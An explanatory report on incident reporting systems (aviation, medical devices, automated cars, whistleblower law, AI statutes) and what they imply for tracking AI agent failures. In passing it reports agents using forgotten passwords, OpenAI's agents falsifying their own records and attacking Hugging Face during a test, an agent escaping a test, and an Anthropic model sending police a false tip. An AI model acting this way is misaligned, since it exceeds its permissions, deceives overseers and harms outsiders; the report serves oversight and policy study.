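AI agents are in one way easier to study than aircraft, because developers run them millions of times, often on similar tasks. A confidential reporting system could therefore gather many near misses before a serious accident. If twenty companies reported that agents had found and used forgotten passwords, software makers could respond without knowing exactly how often this happens, much as people in aviation can respond to NASA's alerts.

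Agents can also leave more detailed records than aircraft, and developers can rerun an agent from just before it failed, as Anthropic did. Crash investigators cannot repeat a flight with only one sensor repaired. But the records are useful only if companies keep them and prevent agents from tampering with them, since OpenAI's agents falsified some of theirs. A model's written reasoning is also more like a pilot's testimony than an instrument reading, so it may not accurately explain what the model did.

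NASA's arrangement with pilots is harder to copy. Pilots need a licence to work, and filing a report can protect it. Engineers who supervise agents usually have no such licence, so a regulator's waiver would do little for them. They are more likely to fear being fired or breaching a confidentiality agreement, and the FAA's waiver covers neither. The waiver also excludes deliberate choices, which would be a problem because many agent incidents begin when someone knowingly gives an agent broad permissions or turns off approval.

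Extending the waiver from engineers to companies could make companies less careful, because it is companies that decide how much to spend on prevention. The FAA handles company disclosures separately. Its *Aircraft Certification Service Voluntary Disclosure Reporting Program* (2016) covers manufacturers that choose to disclose apparent violations directly to the regulator. AviationPros' *Advisory Circular AC 00-58 Self-Disclosure* warns that, under a similar programme, the FAA can refuse leniency and shut down a business whose qualifications it doubts. Disclosing on those terms is much riskier than sending a confidential letter to NASA.

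AI also lacks an established equivalent of NASA, which has technical expertise, public funding and no power to punish the people who report incidents to it. METR depends on developers for access, and Enkrypt AI's owner sells security products. The UK AI Security Institute is publicly funded, but it tests models itself and has had its own agent incident.

Removing names would also protect fewer people in AI than in aviation. Thousands of crews fly the same types of plane, so a report without a name or flight number could have come from almost any of them. Only a few companies develop the most advanced AI models, so a report that an unreleased model escaped a hacking test could identify the developer, and perhaps the team, to anyone who follows the industry.

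Airlines also fly the same type of aircraft for decades, so a lesson about its controls stays useful for a long time. AI developers replace models within months, and a new model may behave differently in the same situation. Lessons about permissions should last longer, since a misplaced password is dangerous whichever model finds it. But thousands of businesses connect models to their own tools, so even two agents that use the same model may have little else in common.

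Some critics doubt that other industries can reproduce aviation's success. The sociologist Charles Perrow argued in *Normal Accidents* (1984) that airlines face unusual pressure to be safe because crashes are public, influential people fly, and passengers can avoid an airline or a type of plane. He contrasted this with shipping, where the victims were mostly sailors with little influence. An agent that quietly corrupts an insurer's records creates even less pressure for safety than a shipwreck, because the victims may never learn what happened.

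Carl Macrae, who has studied how airlines analyse incidents, made a different criticism in *The problem with incident reporting* (2016). Macrae argued that hospitals had copied incident reporting from aviation but concentrated on collecting large numbers of reports, while airline safety teams used reports to find and investigate unfamiliar risks. The results of HHS OIG's 2025 study fit this criticism. Hospitals had investigated only 17 of the 48 captured events for which there was enough information, and 11 of those investigations led to changes.

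Macrae mainly warns about how to run a reporting system, whereas Perrow's argument suggests that companies may have little reason to want one. Neither argument rules out an audit like HHS OIG's, which does not depend on anyone's willingness to report. Reviewers could draw a random sample of agent runs, look for harm and check how much of it the company had already recorded.

Harm to hospital patients is common, but serious agent failures may be rare. HHS OIG found about 300 events among only 780 patients. If one agent run in 10,000 caused harm, reviewers would need to examine about three million runs to find as many. People could not read that much, so AI systems would have to do most of the screening, and reviewers would then need to measure how many failures the screening missed.

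## Compulsory manufacturer reports on medical devices and automated cars

Hospitals miss much of the harm to patients, partly because staff decide what is worth reporting. American makers of medical devices and automated cars have less choice. Federal rules list the failures they must report, set a deadline and let a regulator punish companies that fail to report, although the companies still write the reports themselves. In the decision rule for disclosure, these rules raise P, the penalty for concealment.

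### What device manufacturers must report

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) requires manufacturers to report when they learn that one of their medical devices may have caused or contributed to a death or serious injury. They must also report some near misses, namely malfunctions that hurt nobody but would probably cause death or serious injury if they happened again. Manufacturers normally have 30 calendar days to report, or five working days if they must act to prevent an unreasonable risk of substantial public harm.

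Suppose an infusion pump delivers a drug too quickly and a nurse stops it in time. The manufacturer has to judge whether a repeat would probably injure someone seriously. If its staff decide that a nurse would usually notice, they may conclude they don't have to report the event.

The FDA collects the reports in a public database called MAUDE (Manufacturer and User Facility Device Experience). It uses them to decide whether to issue warnings or pursue recalls, according to the Association of Health Care Journalists' *Medical device manufacturers often delay reporting adverse safety events, study says* (2025). Filing a report is not an admission that the device was at fault. This gives manufacturers less reason to avoid reporting, but it also makes a report weak evidence of what caused an injury. MAUDE also doesn't record how often people use each device, so researchers cannot calculate a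 failure rate from it alone.

### Late reports and hidden reports

*Late adverse event reporting from medical device manufacturers* (Everhart, Karaca-Mandic and colleagues, 2025) examined more than 4.4 million reports that manufacturers filed between September 2019 and December 2022. Of these, 13.6% missed the 30-day deadline (Becker's Hospital Review, *1 in 3 FDA safety reports filed late*). Most of the late reports, 9.1% of all reports, arrived after more than 180 days (HealthDay, *Considerable Proportion of Medical Device Adverse Events Reported Late*, 2025). Roughly another 15% had missing or invalid dates, so nobody could tell whether they were on time.

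Three manufacturers filed about half of the late reports, according to Healthcare Purchasing News' *About One Third of Medical Device Adverse Events* (2025). A researcher who plotted reports by arrival date could therefore mistake one company clearing its backlog for a sudden fault in its product. The devices with many late reports included infusion pumps and continuous glucose monitors.

The study could measure delay only for reports that eventually arrived, and it had to rely on the manufacturers' own dates for when they learned of each event. It therefore shows that many companies missed the deadline, but not how many events they never reported. In an editorial quoted in BMJ Group's *Late adverse event reporting may prevent early detection of patient safety concerns* (2025), other researchers called for active surveillance using data from routine health care. The hospital audits support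 that approach.

The FDA itself kept some reports out of public view. From the late 1990s it let some manufacturers report well-known problems in periodic summaries instead of filing individual public reports. Kaiser Health News revealed in March 2019 that companies had reported at least 1.1 million incidents this way since 2016. In 2016 the public database, MAUDE, showed 84 injuries or malfunctions involving surgical staplers, while companies reported nearly 10,000 stapler malfunctions out of public view. A surgeon who checked MAUDE before choosing a stapler would have greatly underestimated how often staplers failed.

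The FDA ended the programme in 2019 and published the old records, which covered about 5.7 million incidents. The manufacturers had not necessarily broken any rules. The FDA had the information and wanted to avoid processing millions of repetitive forms, but outsiders could not check its judgement. The FDA still accepts summaries of some malfunctions but now publishes them, so one record in MAUDE can represent many events.

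### When the device contains AI

MAUDE's forms work best when an identifiable device breaks at an identifiable moment. But an AI system that reads scans can become less accurate without breaking. For example, it might miss slightly more tumours after a hospital buys a new scanner, and no single missed tumour would show the decline.

Handley and colleagues (2024) reviewed 429 reports about AI-enabled devices. They judged that AI might have played a part in 25% of the cases and that another 35% had too little information to tell. Readers therefore often could not determine AI's role, even after a company had reported an event to the regulator.

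Lyell and colleagues (2023) studied 266 reports about devices that use machine learning and found that problems with input data contributed to 82% of events. The reports may overstate this share because staff can spot a blurred image more easily than a wrong conclusion drawn from a clear one, though bad input may still be the main danger. Mistakes in using the devices made up only 7% of events but were about four times as likely to involve harm. Babic and colleagues (2025) found that a few products accounted for nearly all the reports about AI devices, and argued that the forms have no good place for gradual failures such as a mismatch between training data and current patients. A low number of reports about an AI device is therefore poor evidence that it works well.

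### The crash-reporting order for automated cars

Since 2021 the US road-safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), has required named companies to report crashes under its Standing General Order. The order covers automated driving systems, which do all the driving in at least some conditions, and Level 2 systems, which steer and control speed while a human driver watches the road. A crash falls under the order if the system was on at any time from 30 seconds before the crash began until it ended, so a company cannot exclude a crash because the software handed control back just before impact.

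NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025) sets out the current triggers:

| Type of system | Report within five calendar days | Report by the 15th of the next month |
|---|---|---|
| Automated driving | Death, transport to hospital, a person on foot or a bicycle hit, airbag deployment, or a vehicle towed away | Damage likely to exceed $1,000, or less if the automated car hit something or was the only vehicle involved |
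| Level 2 | The same, except for towing | Nothing |

The deadline runs from when the company receives notice, which can come from a news story or an unverified allegation in a lawsuit. Unlike under the securities rule on cyber incidents, a company cannot delay the start by taking longer to investigate. Companies face penalties of up to $27,874 per violation per day for late, incomplete or untruthful reports, with a maximum of about $139 million for a related series of violations.

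However, a company can report only the crashes it learns about. When NHTSA closed an investigation of Tesla's Autopilot in 2024, it noted that Tesla did not learn of every crash, even severe ones. A car could send data only if it had a mobile signal and its antenna had survived, and Tesla mostly received data when a device such as an airbag had fired. Only about 18% of crashes reported to American police involve an airbag deployment. In August 2025, NHTSA opened an inquiry into Tesla reports that had arrived months late. Tesla blamed a fault in its data collection, which it said it had fixed.

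NHTSA's 2025 amendment gave companies five days instead of one to report severe crashes, added the damage threshold for minor ones, and stopped requiring Level 2 reports when towing was the only trigger. NHTSA's chief counsel said in FleetOwner's *NHTSA loosens autonomous vehicle regulations* (2025) that companies could now develop "faster and spend less time on unnecessary process".

Some of the cuts removed little of value, such as duplicate reports from several companies about one crash, but others removed information. Companies no longer have to confirm each month that they had no crashes to report, so a company can now hide a crash by filing nothing, whereas under the old rule it also had to make a false statement. The amended form also dropped the postcode of the crash, which researchers need to compare similar roads, though Waymo notes that NHTSA restored it in September 2025.

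NHTSA's *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026) rejects commenters' requests to collect data on mileage and near misses or to have someone verify the reports. It describes the reporting order as an "early-warning mechanism" for finding defects, not a tool for comparing companies, and argues that verification would delay reports. The agency can demand more details when it investigates, and it checks the reports against police records, news stories and complaints. These arguments are reasonable for a defect investigator, but researchers need mileage data from another source to calculate how often automated cars crash.

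### What Tesla and Waymo make public

NHTSA publishes the reports every month, but companies can ask it to withhold three fields as confidential business information: the version of the automation, whether the car was operating in the conditions its system was designed for, and the written narrative.

In the federal data for 2025, Tesla withheld its crash narratives, including those about its new robotaxi service in Austin, while Waymo generally left its narratives readable. A reader of a Tesla record could learn that a crash had happened and whether an airbag had deployed, but usually not what the car had done beforehand. The redactions kept this information from outside researchers and competitors, but NHTSA could still read the full text.

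Waymo also publishes its driverless miles by city and the federal report number for each crash in its analysis, so anyone can look up the crashes and repeat the calculation. Tesla publishes the average distance between crashes for cars using its driver-assistance features and compares it with a national average. That figure accounts for distance driven, but drivers use these features heavily on motorways, which have fewer crashes per mile than city streets. Without a matching list of crashes and roads, outsiders cannot properly correct for the difference.

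### What Cruise told its regulators

At about 9:29 p.m. on 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a woman who was crossing against a red light and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi. The taxi, which belonged to Cruise, a company controlled by General Motors (GM), ran her over and stopped. Its software did not detect that she was underneath, so the taxi then tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet.

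The best account of what followed is a report by Quinn Emanuel, a law firm that Cruise and GM hired to investigate. The report, released by Cruise (2024), draws on 88 interviews and more than 205,000 documents. The first news stories had wrongly blamed Cruise for the initial collision, and executives spent the night trying to correct them. At 3:45 a.m. an engineer told colleagues that the car had moved again with the woman beneath it. More than 100 employees had this information before the company briefed its regulators later that day.

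Notes from before the meeting with NHTSA include the view that the second movement was the "biggest issue candidly". The staff planned to play a 45-second video of the whole event and answer questions. In the meeting, none of them mentioned the dragging, and the video failed before it reached that part.

| Audience | What Cruise provided | Did they learn of the dragging? |
|---|---|---|
| Journalists, 3 October | A video ending before the dragging, and a statement that the car had stopped immediately | Not from Cruise |
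| NHTSA, morning of 3 October | A spoken summary and a video that cut out | No |
| NHTSA, afternoon of 3 October | The full video, then a written report that omitted the dragging | Yes, from the video |
| California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), 3 October | A spoken summary and a video whose content both sides dispute | No, according to the DMV |
| San Francisco fire, police and transport officials, 3 October | The full video, which played properly | Yes, and Cruise confirmed it when they asked |

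The city officials asked to see the video again, and staff played it as many as six times, which is probably how the dragging became public. A member of San Francisco's governing board told a Forbes reporter about it, and Forbes published the story on 6 October. Cruise had chosen not to answer the reporter's questions, to avoid more coverage.

Cruise was slower to change its written reports to NHTSA. A paralegal drafted the first, and a senior lawyer and the communications director had to approve it. NHTSA's form required "pre-crash, crash, and post-crash details", but the narrative stopped at the collision. In the next report, on 10 October, Cruise stated that it had no updates. Cruise described the car's second movement only in the third report, on 3 November, after GM had urged it to do so.

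By then the DMV had suspended Cruise's driverless permits. On 24 October the DMV said that Cruise had failed to disclose the dragging and that the department had learned of it from another agency. Most of the Cruise staff at the DMV meeting remembered showing the full video, but one shared the DMV's recollection, and a search of the presenter's computer could not settle who was right. Quinn Emanuel thought Cruise had probably played the full video or tried to, but called the dispute "really beside the point" because nobody at Cruise had told the DMV about the dragging.

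### True statements and a false impression

Two of Cruise's statements misled anyone who relied on them, although both can be read as literally true. Cruise told journalists that the car "came to a complete stop immediately after impacting" the woman, and the car did stop before it moved again. The report of 10 October can be read as true because Cruise already knew about the dragging when it filed its first report, so nothing on this point had changed since then.

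The omission also changed the apparent cause. The first half of the event was mainly a human driver's fault, and Cruise's car could perhaps have done little about it. The second half was a failure of the automated system, which failed to detect that a person was underneath and followed its routine for clearing the road. A researcher with only the first report would have classified the case as human error and missed the evidence about the software.

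Quinn Emanuel found no proof that anyone had meant to mislead regulators, and blamed poor leadership and an "us versus them" attitude. Its clients were Cruise and GM, and it had not interviewed the regulators. Its report still includes damaging evidence, such as second-hand accounts that an employee was relieved the DMV had not noticed the dragging.

The U.S. Attorney's Office announced in November 2024, in *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*, that Cruise had admitted giving NHTSA a false record with intent to impede, obstruct or influence its investigation. Prosecutors described the first report as "inaccurate and incomplete" because of what it left out. They agreed to defer prosecution for three years in return for a $500,000 fine, a compliance programme and annual reports. The admission is strong evidence that an omission can make a report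 legally false, but it is weaker evidence of anyone's state of mind than a contested verdict would be, because a company may accept such a deal to avoid a trial.

Transport Topics' *Cruise Admits to Falsifying Report Over 2023 Crash* notes that NHTSA had already fined Cruise $1.5 million. California's utilities regulator had also imposed a $112,500 penalty. The three penalties total about $2.1 million, which is small for a company that had cost GM billions. Losing the permit hurt Cruise far more. The company stopped driverless operations nationwide, its chief executive resigned, and it cut about a quarter of its staff. GM stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024.

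Compulsory reporting helped in this case even though the company's narrative was not honest. NHTSA had asked for the video and could compare it with the report, and the omission was easy to prove because the form required post-crash details. Today's order would give a company in Cruise's position five days to write its first report instead of one, so ignorance would be a weaker excuse. But the order requires later updates only when the company receives materially new or different information. Companies should still correct errors, though they no longer have a fixed date on which they must review the report again.

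### What Waymo's miles add

By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in five metropolitan areas. They were involved in about 180 crashes in which someone reported an injury. Readers need a baseline to judge from that count whether the fleet is safe. Waymo estimates that human drivers would have had about 1,020 such crashes over the same distance in the same areas.

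| Outcome | Waymo crashes per million miles | Human benchmark | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% lower |
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% lower |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% lower |

Critics can still dispute the benchmark, which Waymo's researchers constructed. The researchers raised the human injury rate on the assumption that people do not report 32% of injury crashes to the police. Removing that correction lowers the human rate from 3.77 to about 2.56 per million miles (3.77 × 0.68). Waymo's rate would then be 74% lower than the human rate instead of 82% lower, so a large difference remains without the correction. Waymo made no such correction for airbags or serious injuries, which probably favours the human drivers in those comparisons.

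A correction for location may matter more. Waymo weights the human figures towards the parts of each city where its cars drive most, because busy districts have more crashes. This is fairer than using a citywide average, but it cannot adjust for factors such as time of day, because the available mileage data do not show how much people drive at each hour. The comparison also excludes motorways. Its human drivers include people who are drunk or driving old cars, which is appropriate for deciding whether replacing today's average driver would reduce injuries, but not for choosing between Waymo and a sober professional driver.

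The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research group that American insurers fund, made its own comparison in *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026). It started with federal crash reports from several companies for 2021 to 2024, then removed hundreds of duplicates and about a quarter of the reported crashes, including some where no crash had actually happened. IIHS judged that a person would probably have reported only 22% of the remaining 736 crashes to the police. Dividing the raw count by miles driven would therefore have made automated cars look much worse than human drivers, whose crashes are usually counted from police reports.

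Over about 50 million driverless miles, Waymo had 64 crashes that met this standard, a rate 68% below the human rate. Its rate of injury crashes was 81% lower, close to Waymo's own result. Results varied widely by city. In San Francisco, the rate for all police-reportable crashes was only 35% lower, whereas in Waymo's analysis the injury crash rate there was 90% lower. The two figures cover different periods and kinds of crash, and Waymo's weighting by location may explain some of the gap. In Austin, Waymo's rate was 4% higher, but the sample was small.

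IIHS's work is good evidence that Waymo's advantage did not come from choosing a convenient method. It is weaker evidence that the underlying data are accurate, because IIHS also relied on Waymo's crash reports and mileage. IIHS could not calculate crash rates for the other companies because only Waymo had volunteered its driverless mileage. Companies with poor records have little reason to volunteer theirs, so the public has the best evidence about a company that expected its record to look good.

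Deaths are still too rare to support a firm conclusion. At the recent national rate of about 1.2 deaths per 100 million miles, the distance Waymo has driven would result in about three deaths, and chance alone could easily produce one or six. For this reason, Waymo does not publish a separate comparison for fatal crashes.

Waymo's analysis also leaves out crashes in which its car touched nothing, such as when the car stops suddenly and two vehicles behind it collide. Police data omit vehicles that made no contact, so the exclusion keeps the comparison fair, but it removes cases relevant to studying how automated cars disturb other traffic. The analysis also pools every software version since driverless service began. If the latest version had twice the crash rate of the others but had driven only 5% of the miles, it would raise the overall crash rate by just 5%.

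## Whistleblowers and leaked documents

More than 100 Cruise employees knew that the taxi had dragged the woman before the company briefed its regulators. As far as is publicly known, none of them reported it outside the company. An employee who had done so would have been a whistleblower, an insider who reports wrongdoing or danger to a manager, a regulator or the press. Some give their names, while others leak documents or talk to journalists anonymously.

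### What insiders can add

Insiders are most useful for learning what a company knew and how it responded. An early draft can show what staff believed before anyone edited the text for a wider audience. An Amazon document once listed AI-assisted changes as a factor in the company's outages, and the public knows this only because journalists saw a version from before the reference was removed.

An insider may also know that somebody raised an alarm. Before OpenAI published its August report, only an insider could have told the public that staff had advised letting the hacking test continue after the alert of 27 June. Employees may know about earlier incidents too. The senior AWS employee who mentioned at least two outages gave the public a little information about how often they happen, which companies rarely volunteer.

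Insiders can usually say less about why an agent acted as it did. At best they have read the same transcripts as the company's investigators, and Anthropic's investigators at first misjudged the transcripts they read.

### Why their accounts can mislead

An honest insider may know only part of what happened. At OpenAI, responders found the agents' message board in June, but leaders apparently still had not heard of it in early July, so the two groups would have given very different accounts.

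Some insiders also have a grievance. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) describes a safety executive whom OpenAI fired in January 2026, within weeks of her objecting to a product launch and raising concerns about children's safety. OpenAI said the dismissal was unrelated to her objections and accused her of discriminating against a male employee, which she denies. Outsiders cannot tell who is right. A grievance is a good reason to check a claim, but retaliation also causes grievances, so ignoring every aggrieved source would mean ignoring many who told the truth.

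Anonymity protects sources but hides their motives and their position in the company. It can also hide that two newspapers spoke to the same person.

Leaks are a poor basis for counting incidents. People have more reason to leak when they think the official account is wrong, and journalists prefer dramatic stories.

### How to weigh an insider's account

A reader can first check how many sources make a claim and whether they are independent. Suppose, for illustration, that a source is four times as likely to make a claim if it is true as if it is false. One source then multiplies the odds that the claim is true by 4, and two independent sources multiply them by 16. Four people who all heard the story from the same colleague provide little more evidence than one of them would.

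A source's reliability also depends on whether they saw the event, read the logs or only heard about it. Documents are usually better evidence than memory, though a draft can contain mistakes. Specific details such as a time, a command or the length of an outage are valuable because the company could easily refute them if they were wrong.

The company's denial is worth reading closely to see which details the company disputes and which it doesn't address. Silence about a detail is not an admission, since lawyers may have advised it. But a company that publishes a point-by-point correction has a clear reason to include every serious error it can find.

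Later evidence can show whether a source's account was accurate. For example, OpenAI's August report largely confirmed what Reuters's sources had said in July about how late the company noticed the attack.

The same tests apply to the reports about Amazon and Meta:

| Test | Amazon's December outage | Amazon's March document | Meta's test break-in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sources | Four people; independence unknown | Two news organisations that saw internal documents | One news site |
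| Direct knowledge | Unclear | Reporters read the text themselves | Unclear |
| Documents | None known | Both versions | None known |
| Checkable details | Kiro's role, 13 hours, no second approval | The deleted phrase | A breach of another company's systems |
| What the company disputed | The cause, and whether a second event affected AWS | AI's role in the outages | Nothing known |
| Later confirmation | Amazon conceded that an AI tool was involved | None of the deletion | Meta confirmed the breach |

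By these tests, the December report is strong evidence that Kiro was involved and weaker evidence of the cause. The March document is strong evidence only of what the draft said. An Amazon spokesperson told Nolan that the meeting staff had prepared the draft for was a "regular weekly operations meeting", which contradicts neither the draft nor the deletion. Meta has confirmed its breach, so the number of original sources hardly matters now.

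Nolan also quotes an unnamed Amazon engineer who said that people rely on AI so heavily that "essentially they stop reviewing the code altogether". This is one person's account, with no team or date that anyone could check, so it is weak evidence of how often engineers skip code reviews. It would still be a good reason for an audit of Amazon's reviews.

### Research on fraud and internal complaints

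Most research on whistleblowers is about fraud and other misconduct by people. In *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (2009, published in the Journal of Finance in 2010), Dyck, Morse and Zingales studied how 216 alleged frauds at large American companies came to light between 1996 and 2004. They began with 2,171 shareholder lawsuits, kept those against domestic companies with at least $750 million in assets, then removed dismissed cases and settlements under $3 million. For each remaining case, they searched about 800 news articles for the person or organisation that had started the exposure. For Enron, they credited the Texas edition of the Wall Street Journal instead of Sherron Watkins, the employee the press usually names.

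Employees exposed 17% of the frauds, the media 13%, regulators outside finance 13%, auditors 10%, and the SEC 7%. Weighting the cases by the size of fines and settlements raises the media's share to 24%, which suggests that journalists concentrate on the biggest cases.

Employees stayed unnamed in 45% of the cases they exposed. Of the cases with named employees, 82% involved allegations that the company had fired them, forced them out or significantly changed their duties. These percentages come from only about 37 cases.

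Financial rewards seem to have helped expose fraud. People who report fraud against the US government can receive 15% to 30% of what it recovers. In healthcare, where such rewards are more likely, employees exposed 41% of frauds, compared with 14% in other industries. The difference remained after the researchers controlled for other features of the industries. In an earlier version of the study, Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2007) found that rewards improved detection without increasing frivolous lawsuits. However, they found no evidence that the legal protection Congress gave employees in 2002 had any effect. The study covered only about two years after that law, so it could have missed a slow improvement.

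The 17% is a share of exposed frauds, so it does not measure how likely an employee is to expose a given fraud. It may also understate the role of employees, because some of the journalists could have had secret tips from them.

Many employees complain internally first. *Evidence on the Use and Efficacy of Internal Whistleblowing Systems* (Stubben and Welch, 2020) analysed nearly two million reports to the hotlines of more than 1,000 listed American companies. About 55% concerned personnel matters such as harassment, 8% concerned workplace safety, and 0.7% concerned accounting. Companies with more reports later had fewer lawsuits and government fines, and the amounts involved were smaller.

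*Internal Whistleblowing's Counterintuitive Impact on Lawsuits and Settlements* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2018) describes an earlier version of the study, which covered over 900 companies. A company whose hotline use was one standard deviation higher had 6.9% fewer pending lawsuits over the next three years and paid 20.4% less in settlements. The hotlines may have let managers fix problems early, or well-run companies may both encourage complaints and avoid lawsuits. In either case, an AI developer with many internal safety reports is not necessarily more dangerous than one with few.

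### How far fraud resembles agent failure

Whistleblowers cannot reveal agent failures that nobody at the company has detected. Every fraud has at least one human participant, and colleagues often come across evidence of it in their ordinary work, but an agent can fail without any person knowing. For months, no Anthropic employee could have blown the whistle on the January incident, because nobody had read the transcript.

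Fraud is also illegal, whereas a company may break no law by running a risky test or ignoring a warning. A large fraud at a listed company nearly always leads to a shareholder lawsuit, so Dyck and colleagues could start from a list of cases, but researchers have no similar list of agent failures.

AI failures most resemble fraud after someone has noticed them, when people decide to ignore an alert, delete a line from a draft or omit the dragging from a report. Other employees can witness these decisions much as they witness fraud.

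### Secrecy agreements and legal protection

In 2024 Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher leaving OpenAI, refused to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise the company, although refusing put nearly $2 million of his vested shares at risk. OpenAI backed down after press coverage. That June, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind signed an open letter, "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". In it they objected that sweeping secrecy terms kept them from speaking publicly about risks, and that ordinary whistleblower laws protect people who report illegal acts, while many of the risks that worried them were legal.

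California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026 and covers the most advanced AI models, partly fills this gap. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025), it protects people who tell regulators or their employer about violations of the law, or about dangers to public health or safety from a "catastrophic risk". Fisher Phillips' *California Lawmakers Pass Landmark AI Transparency Law for Frontier Models* notes that large developers must also keep an anonymous reporting channel.

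The law defines both covered employees and catastrophic risk narrowly. The text published by FindLaw covers only an employee "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". A catastrophic risk must be a foreseeable risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. An OpenAI responder who thought in June that the hacking test should stop might well have held a qualifying job, but a warning about danger would have been protected only if it concerned harm on that scale. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) reports that late amendments narrowed eligibility.

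According to Sayidali and colleagues, state laws mostly protect only reports of illegality, but New York is an exception. In September 2026 the state's attorney general invited any worker with relevant inside knowledge to report unsafe or illegal AI development through an anonymous portal, according to *New York urges AI workers to report unsafe or illegal development practices* (2026).

In November 2025, the European Commission's AI Office opened a confidential online channel only for reporting suspected breaches of the EU's AI Act. The EU's general whistleblower directive, which protects both employees and contractors from retaliation, was due to apply to such reports from August 2026.

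The United States has no federal whistleblower law specifically for AI. U.S. Congress' *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025), a bill Senator Chuck Grassley introduced that May, would protect employees who report a "substantial and specific" danger to public health, public safety or national security, even if nobody had broken a law. The Senate referred it to a committee. In June 2026 Grassley and Senator Chris Coons proposed nearly the same protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill. A separate draft from that month, Rep. Obernolte's office's *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026), also has a section against retaliation. The National Whistleblower Center, an advocacy group, was still campaigning for Grassley's bill in October, and Congress does not appear to have passed it by early December. If it doesn't pass before the new Congress meets in January 2027,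 its supporters will have to introduce it again.

All these measures rely mainly on forbidding retaliation. The fraud research suggests that this may encourage whistleblowing less than rewards do, at least when whistleblowers risk their careers.

### Who is left out

SB 53 protects only employees, not contractors. Anthropic's test environments came from an outside firm, Irregular, whose staff could have been the first to notice that the machines were online. Grassley's defence amendment would protect contractors, according to Sayidali and colleagues. SB 53 also leaves out a developer's ordinary engineers, such as someone in another department who reads an alarming transcript. They would have to rely on older laws, which mostly protect people only if they report something illegal.

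Most companies that use agents fall outside SB 53, which applies to developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, from the Institute for Law & AI, found that only xAI and OpenAI were publicly known to qualify in January 2026, though the list is probably longer now. The law would not protect an employee of an insurer whose agent had corrupted customer records. The federal bill might, since *Grassley Introduces AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, from Chuck Grassley's office, describes it as protecting people "developing and deploying AI". But corrupted insurance records might not count as a danger to public safety.

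### The companies' case for confidentiality

Companies have good reasons to keep some material secret. A detailed account of how an agent escaped a test may describe an unrepaired flaw that attackers could exploit if the account leaked. Transcripts can contain stolen passwords or the private data of a victim's customers. Companies also want to protect trade secrets, which is the reason OpenAI gave for limiting METR's quotations from its agents. Engineers may write less frankly in a postmortem if they expect it to become public. Stubben and Welch write that managers may see even an internal hotline as a liability, because a court could order the company to hand over the reports it receives.

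These arguments favour sending sensitive details to a regulator instead of the press. They do not justify a lifelong ban on criticism, because a former employee can say, without revealing a password or a training method, that managers ignored a warning. The signatories of the 2024 letter accepted that companies could protect their trade secrets.

But a report to a regulator may never reach researchers. According to CalMatters, the public cannot obtain incident reports that companies or their employees send to California's emergency office through records requests. The office can share them with legislators and the governor, sometimes with trade secrets removed. An employee can inform the public by giving the same document to a newspaper, but SB 53's protection for reports to regulators and employers does not cover that disclosure.

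## What current AI laws require companies to report

Companies still mostly decide how, when and what to report after an AI agent escapes a test, as Fischer and Presta observed in *AI Goes Off Script* (2026). Laws that require reports are new. According to *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025), as of July 2025 only China and the EU required incident reports about general-purpose AI, the kind of model behind most agents. California's SB 53 followed in January 2026, and similar laws in New York (the RAISE Act) and Illinois (SB 315) take effect on 1 January 2027. In Britain, the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) lists the lack of compulsory incident reporting among the gaps in the country's rules.

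The EU's AI Act contains two separate reporting duties. One applies to developers of the most capable general-purpose models, and a voluntary code of practice explains how they can comply. The other, in Article 73, applies to AI systems used for purposes the Act classes as high-risk, such as hiring and credit scoring.

| | SB 53 (California) | RAISE Act (New York) | EU duty on general-purpose models | EU Article 73 |
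|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who reports | Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations | As in California | Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, with exceptions | Providers of high-risk systems |
| Trigger | A "critical safety incident" | Nearly the same definition | A "serious incident" | A "serious incident" |
| Deadline | 15 days after discovery | 72 hours after a reasonable belief | 2 to 15 days under the code | 2 to 15 days |
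| Recipient | Office of Emergency Services | Department of Financial Services | European AI Office | National authorities |
| What the public sees | Anonymised annual summary | Broadly as in California | No routine publication | No routine publication |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $3 million for repeat violations | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher | The same |
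| Protection of the report | Exempt from public records requests | Broadly as in California | Confidential, and not an admission of wrongdoing | Confidential |

METR (2026) found the New York and Illinois acts otherwise quite similar to California's. All three states also require a report within 24 hours if an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2026), New York's regulator can shape the rules directly, whereas only the legislature can change the definitions in California's law.

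California can fine only developers with annual revenue above $500 million, although smaller developers of such models must also report. A $1 million fine would be about 0.2% of annual revenue for the smallest company that California can fine.

Reporting deadlines that start when a company discovers an incident don't limit how long discovery takes. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes how an Anthropic model under test sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police in July. Anthropic noticed in late September and told the police in early October. The police complained of a delay of roughly two months, but a company that acted this way would probably meet a 15-day deadline that starts at discovery.

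### California's definition and the Hugging Face incident

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) defines a critical safety incident in four parts. The OpenAI agents' attack on Hugging Face clearly falls outside three of them.

| Part of the definition | What happened | Met? |
|---|---|---|
| Tampering with or theft of a frontier model's weights "that results in death or bodily injury" | Agents copied private data and source code, and nobody was hurt | No |
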